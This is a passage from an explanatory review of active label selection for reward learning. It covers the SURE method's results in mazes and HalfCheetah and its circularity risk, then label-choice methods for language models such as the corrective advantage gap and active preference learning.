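Zhang and colleagues first built small environments that fit the theory exactly. SURE reached 95% of the return available with every label after 12 labels, as many as the exact formula needed. Uniform selection needed 36 labels in the 32-state environment and 132 labels in the 48-state one. This was an easy test for the simpler score because the rewards depended on only eight unknown numbers, and a dozen varied labels nearly determine them.

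The other environments were a larger version of TwoRooms, two mazes, and the running robot HalfCheetah. The table shows the percentage of states that each rule had to label to reach 95% of the full-label return, averaged over 50 runs.

| Rule | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning, adapted to a log | 0.32 | 0.64 | 6.18 |
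| Only the reachability part of SURE | 1.46 | 2.51 | 4.10 |
| Only the uncertainty part of SURE | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.49 |
| Guided | 1.74 | 3.28 | 6.64 |
| Uniform | 2.25 | 2.88 | 7.06 |

In the large maze, whose log has about 4 million entries, SURE needed roughly 6,000 labels and uniform selection needed about 115,000. In TwoRooms, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of the log. Across the four environments, the next best rule needed 1.6 to 4.3 times as many labels as SURE.

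The reachability part of the score helps when the existing labels are spread across a maze, because the most useful new labels are then along the route to the goal. The other part, uncertainty, helps when the existing labels are bunched together and the most useful new ones are in unexplored areas.

SURE has little advantage if a moderately good policy is enough. To reach 80% of the full return on HalfCheetah, it needed 0.30% of the labels, compared with 0.31% for guided selection and 0.36% for uniform selection. It also has to retrain the policy after every batch. In the large maze, it reached 90% of the full return with a thirtieth of the labels that uniform selection needed, but used about 20 times as much computation. The extra computation is worthwhile when a person has to supply the labels, but it may not be if a program can supply them.

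The results don't seem to depend on one learning algorithm. With two others, uniform selection still needed between 4.4 and 13.7 times as many labels as SURE to reach 90%.

### Learning about what already looks good

Using the current policy to choose which states to label is somewhat circular, because the policy depends on the labels collected so far. A mistake in the learned rewards can steer later labels away from the states that would reveal it.

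Suppose the farm robot is standing in the orchard in half of its log and at the pond in the other half. Each place has its own feature, and the first few labels show that the orchard is worth something. The pond has no labels, so its cautious reward is 0 and the orchard becomes the only target. No recording from the pond leads to the orchard, so the pond gets all its weight from the 10% that SURE reserves for the log. With λ = 1 and one label at a time, SURE would ask for about 36 orchard labels before asking about the pond, which might be worth five times as much. Without the 10%, it would not ask about the pond until it ran out of orchard recordings.

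The 64 random labels at the start would almost certainly prevent this on the farm, but on a large map they might miss a small area with a high reward. Zhang and colleagues found that starting with 200 or 400 random labels slightly increased the total number of labels SURE needed, so its early mistakes had little lasting effect in their environments.

Heo et al. (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, describe the same danger in agents that learn from comparisons. If an agent asks only about behaviour its current policy is likely to produce, the answers can be too narrow. The reward model then overfits to the earliest answers and overestimates some values. Their agent keeps asking such questions but sometimes resets its reward model and value estimates. It outperformed earlier methods on walking and object-handling tasks.

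### Choosing what to label for language models

Developers of language models also have to choose which outputs to label. One common method has a model attempt each problem several times and rewards the attempts that match a known correct answer. If no correct answer is available, the method can use the model's most common answer instead.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that training on majority answers alone helps at first and then collapses, because the model keeps reinforcing its own errors. They asked which problems should get true answers when only some can have them. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Their measure, the *corrective advantage gap*, is the distance between the attempts' advantages under the true answer and their advantages under the majority answer.

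For example, suppose five of eight attempts give the same answer.

| What is true | Gap |
|---|---|
| The majority answer is right | 0 |
| The majority answer is wrong, and so are the other three attempts | 2.8 |
| The majority answer is wrong, and two of the other three attempts are right | 5.3 |

A true answer is most useful in the last case, where it stops the model from reinforcing the error and gives it correct attempts to learn from.

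In tests on mathematics problems with three models, choosing problems by this gap gave the largest improvement. Training still collapsed under the other rules, including random choice. Computing the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train small classifiers to predict the gap from the attempts. With true answers for 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat training with no true answers. Because only one side of that comparison had true answers, it is weaker evidence for the selection rule than the test with the exact gap.

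Other researchers choose which reasoning steps or pairs of responses to label. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge each step of a solution. They used a more expensive model to provide labels only where the first model's predictions were uncertain. This halved the labelling and gave results at least as good as ordinary training.

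In direct preference optimization (DPO), a language model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji et al., 2025) matched the performance of ordinary DPO with about half as many human judgments. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that many rules for choosing what to label use general-purpose goals from experimental design that don't suit comparisons. Their rules needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data.

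These gains may not carry over to every kind of training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule that selects prompts where the model is uncertain and then filters pairs of responses by the difference in their estimated rewards. Random selection with the same number of labels was hard to beat. The pairs came from the model being trained, which was already strong, and a random sample of its responses may be varied and relevant enough that a selection rule can improve little on it.
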